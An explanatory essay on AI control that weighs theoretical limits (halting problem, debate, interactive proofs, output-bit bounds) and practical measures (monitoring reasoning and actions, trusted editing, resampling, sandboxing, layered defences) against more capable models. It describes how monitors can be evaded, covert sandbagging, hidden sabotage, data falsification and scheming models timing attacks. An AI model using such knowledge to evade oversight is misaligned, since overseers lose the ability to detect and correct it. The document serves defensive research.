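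Extra time was worth about as much. In fast games, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela played without a rook at a level of 2909 against some of the world's best grandmasters. That is nearly 600 points higher than in slower games, which multiplies its odds of winning by about 30. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (lkaufman, 2025) reports that without extra time, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Security reviewers who have three minutes for each alarm may similarly be much weaker overseers than the same people with an hour.

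Removing options can work even better than adding strength. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, gave up after losing several games in which Leela played without its queen. When Leela played without its bishops and knights, the same person won after about nine attempts. The commenter attributed this to superhuman search being much more powerful when there is a lot to search. With few pieces left, a beginner could check Leela's possible replies one by one. This is the best argument for restricted affordances in the comparison, since it suggests that a large gap in skill matters little once the stronger side has few enough moves.

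The weaker side still has to use its advantage well. In the Jerusalem games at rook odds, everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by a chess program, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. A company that relies on its reviewers to notice everything faces the same problem, but more often.

Odds chess is easier for the weaker side than control would be. The person can see every piece on the board, and the opponent can't regain a rook removed at the start, whereas an untrusted model could regain access if someone forgot to close a connection. Thirty-one games is a small sample, and many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings. The online records are also biased, because people who start winning tend to stop playing or choose a harder handicap.

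The handicaps also become less effective as the programs improve. The Leela Chess Zero project expects its odds-playing versions to keep improving much faster than programs can at ordinary chess, so an extra rook that makes a match fair today will probably not be enough against a later version.

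## Does theory set a ceiling on containing a more capable system?

A mathematical proof might remain useful against stronger opponents for longer than a chess handicap, because it could show that a safeguard works against every possible opponent or that no safeguard can. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle.

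Their proof is correct, but it covers much less than the title suggests. Theorists have also proved that a weak checker can get true answers from a far more capable system. Some of these results hold however capable the system is, though they all rely on assumptions that are hard to meet in practice.

### The halting problem

The impossibility proof builds on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever. The checker would therefore be wrong about that program.

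Alfonseca and colleagues extend this from stopping to doing harm:

1. Suppose a checker can take any program and any input, and always say correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Running *T* in isolation harms nobody.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, the new program never reaches its harmful step.
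5. So the checker's verdict on the new program reveals whether *T* stops.
6. Turing proved that no checker can do this for every *T* and *I*. Therefore, the harm checker can't exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. But the proof doesn't require the machine to be intelligent. Even a simple program with no intelligence can be hard to judge. Imagine one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes a hospital's records if it finds a number that isn't the sum of two primes. Whether this program is harmful depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has remained unproven since 1742.

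### Particular programs, and the right to refuse

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, points out that developers only need to judge the programs they want to run, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems can't be contained, accepts that the impossibility proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

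CSER also suggests that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This looks less practical for the coding agents of 2026, whose job is to write and run new programs. But a developer can still decline to run any particular program an agent writes.

The theorem limits control much less if the checker is allowed to refuse harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if the control strategy blocks the harmful runs and allows all the others. A checker that may refuse some harmless programs doesn't have to solve the halting problem. It could require a proof of harmlessness with every program and refuse any program whose proof it can't verify within an hour. It would sometimes refuse a harmless program, perhaps including the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture, but losing that program would matter to few people.

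Time limits help too. No general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop, but running a program in isolation for an hour shows whether it stops within that hour.

A checker that requires proofs still needs an exact definition of harm, which nobody has. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers have used formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as specified, for restricted tasks such as train scheduling. They doubt that it could work for a machine with powerful sensors that takes the whole world as its input. This objection is better than the one in their paper's title, and it has little to do with the halting problem.

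They also accept that approximate solutions exist, so in the best case the error rate could be arbitrarily small but never zero. Developers who practise AI control have only ever expected to reach an acceptably low rate.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who factors 8,051 by trying the primes in order has to get to the 23rd before finding that it equals 83 × 97, but checking that answer takes one multiplication. For a number with 600 digits, finding the factors can be beyond any known method, while a computer can still check them almost instantly. The check works no matter who found the factors, because even a superintelligence can't make a wrong pair multiply to the right number.

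Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory solving problems takes, makes this distinction precise. A method runs in "polynomial time" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

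It is often easy to check a claim but hard to check its opposite. For example, a colleague can confirm a reviewer's suspicion that a program has a flaw by pointing to the flaw, but there is usually no equally short way to show that a program is sound. An overseer who has to approve a model's code needs to know that it has no flaw, which is the harder claim to check.

### What a weak verifier can learn by asking questions

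Asking questions can make up for some of this. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a weak "verifier" that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that a liar would probably get wrong.

Suppose a woman tells a colour-blind man that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she always knows. If they are the same, nothing she can see depends on the coin, so she can only guess, however clever she is, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The test fails if she can see him swap the balls, for example in a mirror behind him.

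Interactive proofs can establish much more than the colour of a ball. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that a verifier limited to polynomial time can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, even if the computation takes exponentially long. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play. A verifier who could never play that well could still catch a prover lying about the result.

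The theorem assumes that the problem has an exact mathematical definition. But oversight often depends on human judgement, which theorists represent as a "black box" that answers questions without revealing how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that Shamir's theorem is false when the computation can consult a black box. In an extreme case, if a result depends on a million human judgements and a single wrong one would reverse it, the verifier has to check all million.

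Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, recover the guarantee for results that aren't so fragile. They call a computation "robust" if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover commits to a full list of questions and answers and proves that they lead to the claimed result. The verifier then picks 2/ε of the questions at random and puts them to real people. If more than a fraction ε of the prover's answers are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is at most

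$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 0.135.$$

If ε is 1%, that means 200 questions, whether the full list has 10,000 or ten million. About 690 questions would reduce the chance of missing every wrong answer to one in 1,000.

This could work well for a survey of the scientific literature, where a few misread studies rarely change the conclusion. It is much less useful against the harms that control is meant to prevent. A single line can make a million-line program unsafe, and a spot check of 690 lines would almost certainly miss it.

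Chen and colleagues also distinguish two strengths of guarantee. Some of their protocols hold against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. Others, including the one above, require less work from the verifier but hold only against provers limited to polynomial time. These protocols use cryptography to stop the prover from changing its list later, and the cryptography relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. A sufficiently capable model might find a faster way to solve those problems, so these guarantees depend on the model's ability.

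### Debate

A second prover can make up for some of the ability the verifier lacks. This is the idea behind debate with a human judge, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*.

They illustrate the idea with a count of primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. The judge can't count them all, but Alice also has to say how many are in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too. Bob points to it, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

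Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some judge limited to polynomial time would get the right answer if both debaters played perfectly. Chen and colleagues note that this result, unlike Shamir's result for a single prover, still holds when the computation can consult a black box. This difference is the main theoretical reason to prefer two debaters to one prover.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and really compete, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". They say that whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is an empirical question, and measurements with real models have given mixed results.

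Assuming unlimited computing power is a problem because the honest debater needs it too, and a real model can't refute a lie if doing so takes exponentially many steps. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this with "doubly-efficient" debate, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out every step of an argument, the other points to one step it says is wrong, and a person checks that step. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

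This is close to what an overseer would want, but it has several conditions:

- A person with enough time could have checked the entire argument, so the theorem excludes reasoning that no human could follow.
- The models can predict human judgements accurately, and those judgements are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it open whether the results survive if people are wrong about some of the questions.
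- In the more powerful versions, the judge can question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate.
- If human answers vary, the final result must not be too sensitive to them. A number *K* measures this sensitivity, and the number of judgements needed grows with *K*².

A constant number of human judgements can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol for variable human answers, a sensitivity of *K* = 1 would require about 20 million judgements of the one disputed step. Better constants would reduce this number, and the protocol for consistent answers needs far fewer judgements.

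*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge must read in an idealised debate between two all-powerful provers, Alice and Bob, about a fixed mathematical function. Suppose the function takes about a billion simple logical steps, each combining two bits. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 30 bits to learn which step Bob means, then three more for that step's two inputs and its result. The judge can settle the computation from those 33 bits, although reading all of it would take a person several lifetimes.

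### Arguments too tangled for either side to check

It is sometimes hard to find the wrong step in an argument, even when the conclusion is known to be false. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A standard test quickly tells Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that Alice is wrong about at least one range. He would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If he picks a range anyway, Alice can divide it into ten smaller ones, and he has the same problem again.

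Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice doesn't have to be more capable than Bob to cause it, or even know where her own error is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

The solution is to change Bob's job from finding the flaw to giving a probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice gains points only if she can identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can tell which of the ten ranges contains a factor, Bob can give each a 10% chance of containing one. Whichever range Alice picks probably contains none, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little.

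Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with computing power comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice can win too, but only if her argument is "stable", which means that small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. For safety, the debate rejects even correct arguments if they aren't stable, because they can't be distinguished from false ones.

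For control, too much of that work may be unstable. If an argument has *q* parts and all of them must be right, ρ equals *q*, and the debate takes no less effort than checking the full argument. A claim that a program has no security flaws usually has this structure, since one flaw makes it false. "Comparable" computing power is also a generous description, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 8 to the power *q*, which is 64 if Alice splits the argument into two parts at a time and about a billion if she splits it into ten.

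The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which three later co-authors found and corrected. Such errors are normal in mathematics, but they are a reason not to base a safety case on a single recent proof.

### Counting the possible outputs

The simplest guarantee comes from limiting the system's output, and it needs no second model. A system that can output only *b* bits can produce at most $2^b$ different outputs, because each bit has two possible values. Ten bits allow 1,024 outputs, and 20 bits allow about a million. If people decide in advance how they will respond to each output, the system can only trigger one of those responses, however capable it is.

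Suppose engineers have eight bridge designs and ask a superintelligence which is best. It answers with a number from 1 to 8, which takes three bits. If all eight designs are safe, the worst it can do is pick the least useful one.

The bound limits how many results are available, but not how bad they are. If the question is whether to launch a missile, a one-bit answer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to restrict an AI to yes-or-no answers so that it has less opportunity to manipulate people. They also mention Bostrom's view that even minimal communication can't fully guarantee safety. Both can be right, because the restriction can make persuasion harder without preventing the AI from giving a wrong answer to an important question.

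More options also give a hostile system more chances to find a bad one. Suppose a trusted process generates designs for a new battery, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous fault that people would miss. A person who picked at random would almost never choose a faulty design. A hostile system that can recognise the faults will choose a faulty design whenever the list contains one. With *p* as the chance that any given design is faulty, the chance that the list contains at least one is at most $2^b p$. If the faults are independent, the exact figures are:

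| Bits the system may output | Designs it can choose from | Chance that at least one is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | About 1 million | 65% |
| 30 | About 1 billion | Almost 100% |

With ten bits of output, even a perfect adversary can do harm at most about one time in 1,000. This limit holds only if the untrusted model had no part in making the list of designs, because writing the designs takes far more output than the few bits used to choose one.

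It is easy to undercount the bits a system can send. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million sequences of answers. If the system can also refuse to answer, each question has three possible outcomes, and the total is about 3.5 billion. A crash or the timing of an answer can also carry information. The information from many copies adds up if someone combines their answers.

Ordinary work also needs outputs with far too many bits for the bound to help. A message of 280 seven-bit characters has about $10^{590}$ possible values, and nobody can decide in advance how to respond to each one. Limiting a system to a set of outputs small enough to list is therefore practical only for some kinds of work.

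### Which limits depend on the system's ability?

| Result | Does the system's ability matter? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| No checker can judge every program | No, it applies to simple programs too | The checker may not refuse harmless programs |
| Interactive proofs with the stronger guarantee | No | The task is exact or robust |
| Interactive proofs that use cryptography | Yes | The system can't break the cryptography |
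| Original debate | Yes, the honest side has to play perfectly | The debaters really compete |
| Doubly-efficient debate | No, the dishonest side may have unlimited computing power | People could have checked the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | Yes, relative to its opponent | Honest arguments are stable |
| Counting bound | No | There are no uncounted outputs |

None of these results identifies a capability level at which containment must fail. The halting problem rules out a perfect judge of all programs, but that limit doesn't depend on how capable a model is. In debate, the ability gap between the debaters matters most, because the judge can be far weaker than both. Debate theory therefore offers less to a developer whose best model has no equally capable opponent that really tries to win.

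Some guarantees depend on incentives instead. Overman and Bayati study a setup in which the overseer can step in only when the agent asks for help. They prove that if the incentives meet certain conditions, the agent can't gain by acting more independently in a way that harms the overseer.

Even the guarantees that hold against unlimited ability assume that the system can only send messages. The colour-blind man's test assumes that there is no mirror, and the counting bound assumes that the system can't tamper with the software that limits it to *b* bits. A real model runs on computers with flaws, and a more capable model is better at finding them. The theorems don't cover these flaws, which are probably where ability matters most. The best a developer can do is to make whatever flips the coin or counts the bits simple enough for people to check completely.

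## What does each control measure depend on, and does that survive above human level?

Control measures differ in how much they rely on the overseer understanding the model's work. For comparison, a firm's owner can lock the safe without knowing any accountancy, but must understand the entries to benefit from reading the ledger. A more capable model directly undermines some measures and barely affects others, so they probably won't all stop working at the same level of capability.

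### Monitoring

A monitor can catch harm only if the harm leaves a trace in what the monitor checks and the monitor can recognize it as harmful. The monitor doesn't have to be able to do the untrusted model's work, just as someone who couldn't write a database can still see that a program is about to delete one.

A monitor that sees only a model's actions would probably flag many highly destructive ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September. The monitor would have much more trouble detecting deliberately bad safety research, because deliberate mistakes look like honest ones.

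Above human level, even a model's honest work becomes hard to follow. Suppose a model takes 10,000 actions a day and its monitor can't understand 1% of them. People could investigate those 100. If the share rises to 40% with a more capable model, people have to investigate 4,000 mostly innocent actions every day or let them through.

The chain of thought has been so useful because it narrows this gap. A weak monitor may not be able to work out what a piece of code is for, but it can read the model's written explanation. This works only if the model has to write down its reasoning to do the harm and doesn't shape the text for its readers. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

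A monitor also has to be fast. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. A model that works ten times as fast as a person could do five hours of skilled work in that time. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that, under Google DeepMind's June 2026 control roadmap, the company would review reversible actions afterwards but block high-risk ones in real time.

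### How long will reasoning stay readable?

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour, compared with earlier models. The monitor in most of these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. Much of the drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap mostly closed, although Astra remained harder to monitor in two of the test settings. A developer could therefore recover some readability by making the model reason at greater length.

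Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions along with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. A model that can't follow such an instruction is unlikely to be good at hiding a plan, though following it doesn't show that a model can hide one. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, called this inability reassuring, but Astra's results removed that reassurance about six months later.

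Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute found that, with no written reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving a competition mathematics problem that takes people 30.9 minutes. The equivalent for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the figure is right and also applies to sabotage, which nobody has shown, Astra could form a plan that would take a person half an hour to work out, and leave no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

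Astra doesn't yet seem able to disguise long reasoning as something else. OpenAI asked it to do a programming job while secretly solving hard mathematics problems that needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. A monitor that could read everything detected this every time, though it had the advantage of looking specifically for mathematics. Measured safety can also fall when the attacker has information about the protocol. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning lowered the share of attacks that the monitor caught.

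The usual advice for keeping a model's reasoning readable is never to reward or punish it in training, since a model penalized for suspicious thoughts may learn to stop writing them down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines hide the reasoning from automated graders for this reason. But Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on the model. The precaution may be necessary, but it doesn't appear to be sufficient.

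A company could also lose readable reasoning through an engineering decision made to save money, even if the model becomes no more capable. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the idea further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

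Developers already write as if this kind of monitoring will eventually stop working. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind's roadmap relies on reading a model's reasoning only until models learn to conceal it or to think without text, and it calls for stronger safeguards when there are signs of either. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described an approach to detecting when a model's ability to reason about its own goals gave it the potential to undermine human control. It called the approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for how much risk the company would accept. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), the company's safety team says its research lets developers keep reasoning transparent "for longer than would have happened by default". Developers could use the extra time to build better monitors.

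OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to naming a level of ability. It sorts models into three tiers by their potential to escape control. A tier 2 model works at about the level of a human expert and can evade chain-of-thought monitoring. A tier 3 model outperforms the top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, and they define levels of risk without predicting when models will reach them. A model could surpass the top experts at most work without the stealth that tier 3 also requires, but putting both in one tier suggests that OpenAI expects them to arrive at around the same time. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, is more pessimistic. It rates the chances as "very high" that the chain of thought will be unable to serve its present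 purpose within a year.

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its alignment tests had improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the primary lever against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. That may be sensible for a company, but it gives up the premise of AI control, which is that safety should not depend on the model being aligned. The alignment tests are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

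### Looking inside the model

Monitors can also read a model's internal activity. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes a plan to watch for patterns that accompany deception, a method the company compares to brain scans. If those patterns reliably indicated deception, a monitor could detect it without understanding the model's work or identifying which line of code was deceptive.

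This measure depends on the patterns meaning the same thing in the untrusted model as in the models used to find them. Researchers find them by studying models they have instructed or trained to misbehave, and a model with aims of its own might think differently. In one of its hypothetical 2024 sketches, Anthropic would address this by testing the method on several deliberately misaligned models. It would also avoid using the patterns in training, so that the model gets no feedback that could teach it to suppress them. According to the sketch, suppressing them without that feedback would take ability far beyond what Anthropic then considered plausible.

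It is hard to say how this condition changes with capability. A more capable model might represent ideas more cleanly, which would help. But it might also use concepts that nobody has a label for, and a monitor that looks for known signs of deception would miss them.

### Trusted editing

A trusted model has to do more as an editor than as a monitor. It has to fix the suspicious part of the output and keep the result useful, so it must be able to do enough of the task itself.

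The programming and logic problems that Elasky and colleagues used to study debate give a rough idea of how quickly this gets harder. Suppose a weaker model replaces a stronger model's answer with its own whenever the answer looks suspicious. The last column shows how much of the stronger model's success would remain, assuming the weaker model solves only problems the stronger one can also solve.

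| Stronger and weaker model | Gap in Elo points | Problems each solves alone | Success that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 95 | 65.2%, 52.0% | 80% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 230 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 430 | 62.5%, 12.5% | 20% |

A real editor would do better than this, because correcting a draft is usually easier than starting from nothing. It would also edit only the work that looks suspicious. If the developer sends 5% of the work to an editor that preserves 20% of its value, 96% of the total value survives. If the developer sends half the work, only 60% survives. Editing will therefore preserve less value once the monitor stops understanding the honest work, because more of the work will look suspicious.

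When only a superhuman model can do a task, the editor must either keep the parts it doesn't understand, which may include the harm, or rewrite them at its own level and lose the benefit of using the stronger model. For example, no weaker model could rewrite a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Some tasks avoid this because the difficult part is small. For example, a strong model could contribute only the idea for a new battery material, which people can test, while a trusted model writes the manufacturing plan. Editing could remain useful well above human level for work that divides this way, but much of the work in a large program probably doesn't.

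### Resampling

A second answer is informative only if it is likely to differ from a harmful first one. If a model does something harmful in a fraction *a* of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* further samples is harmless is

$$1-a^k.$$

For the Astra system card, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of a simulated research task, while Astra did so in only 17 of 10,000. After one falsified run from Sol, four more would include an honest one about 98% of the time, and a reviewer could compare the honest run with the falsified one. With Astra, almost any second run would have exposed the first. But if a model misbehaved in 99% of its runs, four more would include an honest one only 4% of the time.

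If a hostile model attacks rarely, its other samples expose the attack, and if it attacks every time, an ordinary audit has many chances to catch it. Both risks to the model shrink if its choice depends on the situation instead of on chance. A model that always attacked in 36% of situations and never in the rest would have the same average as GPT-5.6 Sol, but resampling within a situation would produce the same behaviour every time. More capable models tend to be more consistent. A model that reliably gets the right answer gives much the same answer each time, and a capable schemer might be just as consistent about when to attack.

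A reviewer also has to recognise the difference between samples, which is easy when the answer is a number. But two programs written honestly for the same job will differ in hundreds of places, whether people or a model wrote them. The longer and more open-ended the task, the less a reviewer can learn from a difference.

A developer can skip the comparison and use whichever sample the monitor rates least suspicious. This filters out bad samples as long as the monitor can detect the harm. If it can't, the least suspicious sample may be the one that hides the harm best. The developer also has to draw the samples before the model acts, because they can't resample an action it has already taken.

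### Restricted affordances

A restriction depends on a sound boundary and a task the model can do inside it. The boundary can hold without anyone understanding the model's work, so restriction is the measure least directly tied to the capability gap.

Whether the boundary is sound depends on how good the model is at finding flaws. OpenAI classes Astra as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also uses sandboxes to limit the models' privileges, virtual machines to isolate them further, and a network perimeter around the whole cluster.

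More capable models can also help defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own boundary before a hostile model finds them. If the boundary is small and rarely changes, the flaws should eventually run out, but that may never happen in a research system that gains new services every week. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has been removing vulnerable shared services and cutting standing privileges, which closes known gaps and leaves less to check.

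A central shut-off called Control Room is an example of a simple boundary. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that it can stop a research job's model from producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that it denies every request if it fails. OpenAI put the check where models generate their output because that code is more uniform and changes less than the code of individual research jobs. The shut-off doesn't depend on understanding the model, but someone has to decide to use it, and that decision depends on monitoring.

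The other condition, that the task fits inside the boundary, becomes harder to meet for commercial reasons more than technical ones. A model can practise mathematics without the internet, but an assistant needs it to answer email. As models become able to do more jobs, companies will want to use them for jobs that need wider access. OpenAI says it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, while alignment and other system-level controls matter more as access widens in deployment.

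Google DeepMind suggests widening AI agents' access gradually. *Why Google DeepMind thinks AI agents need to be treated*, in The Indian Express, reports the company's comparison with a driving instructor who has a second set of controls and lets the student do more as the student improves. This approach suits a model that makes honest mistakes, but a scheming model would behave well until no one could override it.

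Even a perfect boundary has to let the finished work out. If a model writes software in an isolated environment and a hospital then installs it, isolating the model did nothing to check the software. For any task with a complicated product, restrictions leave part of the problem to monitoring and editing.

### Adding layers

Since every measure has a weakness, developers combine them. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. In between, it depends on the correlation *ρ* between their failures:

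$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.01 + 0.09\rho.$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, halfway between those two figures and more than five times the rate for independent layers.

Adding layers doesn't help catch attacks that every layer misses. Suppose every layer misses the same 5% of attacks, and each misses another 5% independently of the other layers. Two layers together miss 5.3% of attacks, and ten still miss about 5%. These rates are averages over the attacks the red team tried. A capable attacker that knew which attacks every layer misses would use only those, and all ten layers would miss nearly all of its attacks.

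The Astra results include a test in which OpenAI instructed the model to carry out hidden sabotage in a copy of the company's own software systems. Monitors that read only the model's reasoning missed much of the sabotage. A monitor designed for the test, which also had access to the model's actions, caught almost all of it, though OpenAI's production system was less reliable at treating such cases as urgent. Monitoring the actions complemented monitoring the reasoning because the sabotage had to happen somewhere in the actions.

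Covert sandbagging was harder to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly on questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught fewer than 11% of the cases. The production system's first AI reviewer could see more than that monitor but caught almost none. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. When a model sandbags by giving a wrong answer, a second layer of monitoring has very little evidence to find, whatever it reads.

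How the layers connect also matters. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that first runs a low-compute check of the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then looks at whatever that check flags, plus a random 5% of the rest. This arrangement saves effort and reduces false alarms, but most attacks have to be noticed twice before anyone acts, so the layers' miss rates don't multiply as those of independent layers would. If each layer missed 10% of the attacks it saw, the pair would miss about 19%. OpenAI sends its frontier training runs and internal coding traffic straight to the reviewer, which avoids this problem for some of the riskiest work.

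Layers of different kinds are the least likely to share a blind spot. A network perimeter and a monitor of written reasoning, for example, have little in common, but both can fail if one security flaw lets the model escape its sandbox and alter the monitor's records. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends storing those records in a form that nobody can edit, which removes one way for the two layers to fail together.

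The table gives the condition behind each measure and how it is likely to change as models become more capable.

| Measure | What it depends on | Expected change with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring actions | Harm leaves a trace that the monitor understands | Weakens early for subtle harm, later for obvious destruction |
| Monitoring written reasoning | The model has to write its reasoning down and doesn't disguise it | Already weakening in 2026 |
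| Monitoring internal activity | Known signs of deception carry over to the untrusted model | Unclear |
| Trusted editing | A weaker model can do enough of the task | Weakens as the gap grows, except where the difficult part is small and testable |
| Resampling | Some samples are harmless and visibly different | Weakens as models become more consistent and tasks more open-ended |
| Restricted affordances: the boundary | The model can't find a way through | Holds longest if the boundary is simple, weakens if it is complex or often changes |
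| Restricted affordances: the task | The model can do useful work inside | Weakens as companies give models jobs that need wider access |
| Layered defence | The layers miss different attacks | Weakens if the model can find a shared blind spot |

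## What does control cost as models do more of the work?

Control measures have downsides even when they work. In the extreme case, a developer who threw away everything the model produced would be safe, but would get no use from a model they had paid for.

How much a developer can afford to spend on control depends on how much more valuable the untrusted model is than the best alternative, usually a weaker model that needs less supervision. Suppose an untrusted model does $100 worth of programming for $20 in computing costs, while a trusted model does $70 worth for $10. The untrusted model yields $80 after computing costs and the trusted model yields $60, so controlling the untrusted model is worth at most $20. A monitor that adds 20% to its computing costs would cost $4. An engineer who spends 15 minutes checking the work at $100 an hour would cost $25, so the developer would do better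 to use the trusted model.

A developer can afford to spend more on controlling a more capable model. If the model's successor did $300 worth of work for the same $20, the developer could spend up to $220 on control, enough for more than two hours of the engineer's time. But the work might also take longer to check, and control could become uneconomic if the cost of checking the work grows faster than its value.

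### The computing bill

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring a model's work takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the model to do that work. The amount varies substantially between kinds of work.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warns that a 20% increase during development will squeeze profits and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. This probably overstates the cost, because the 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. If that were half of a company's computing, the total bill would rise by 10%. eWeek also reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost directly to customers.

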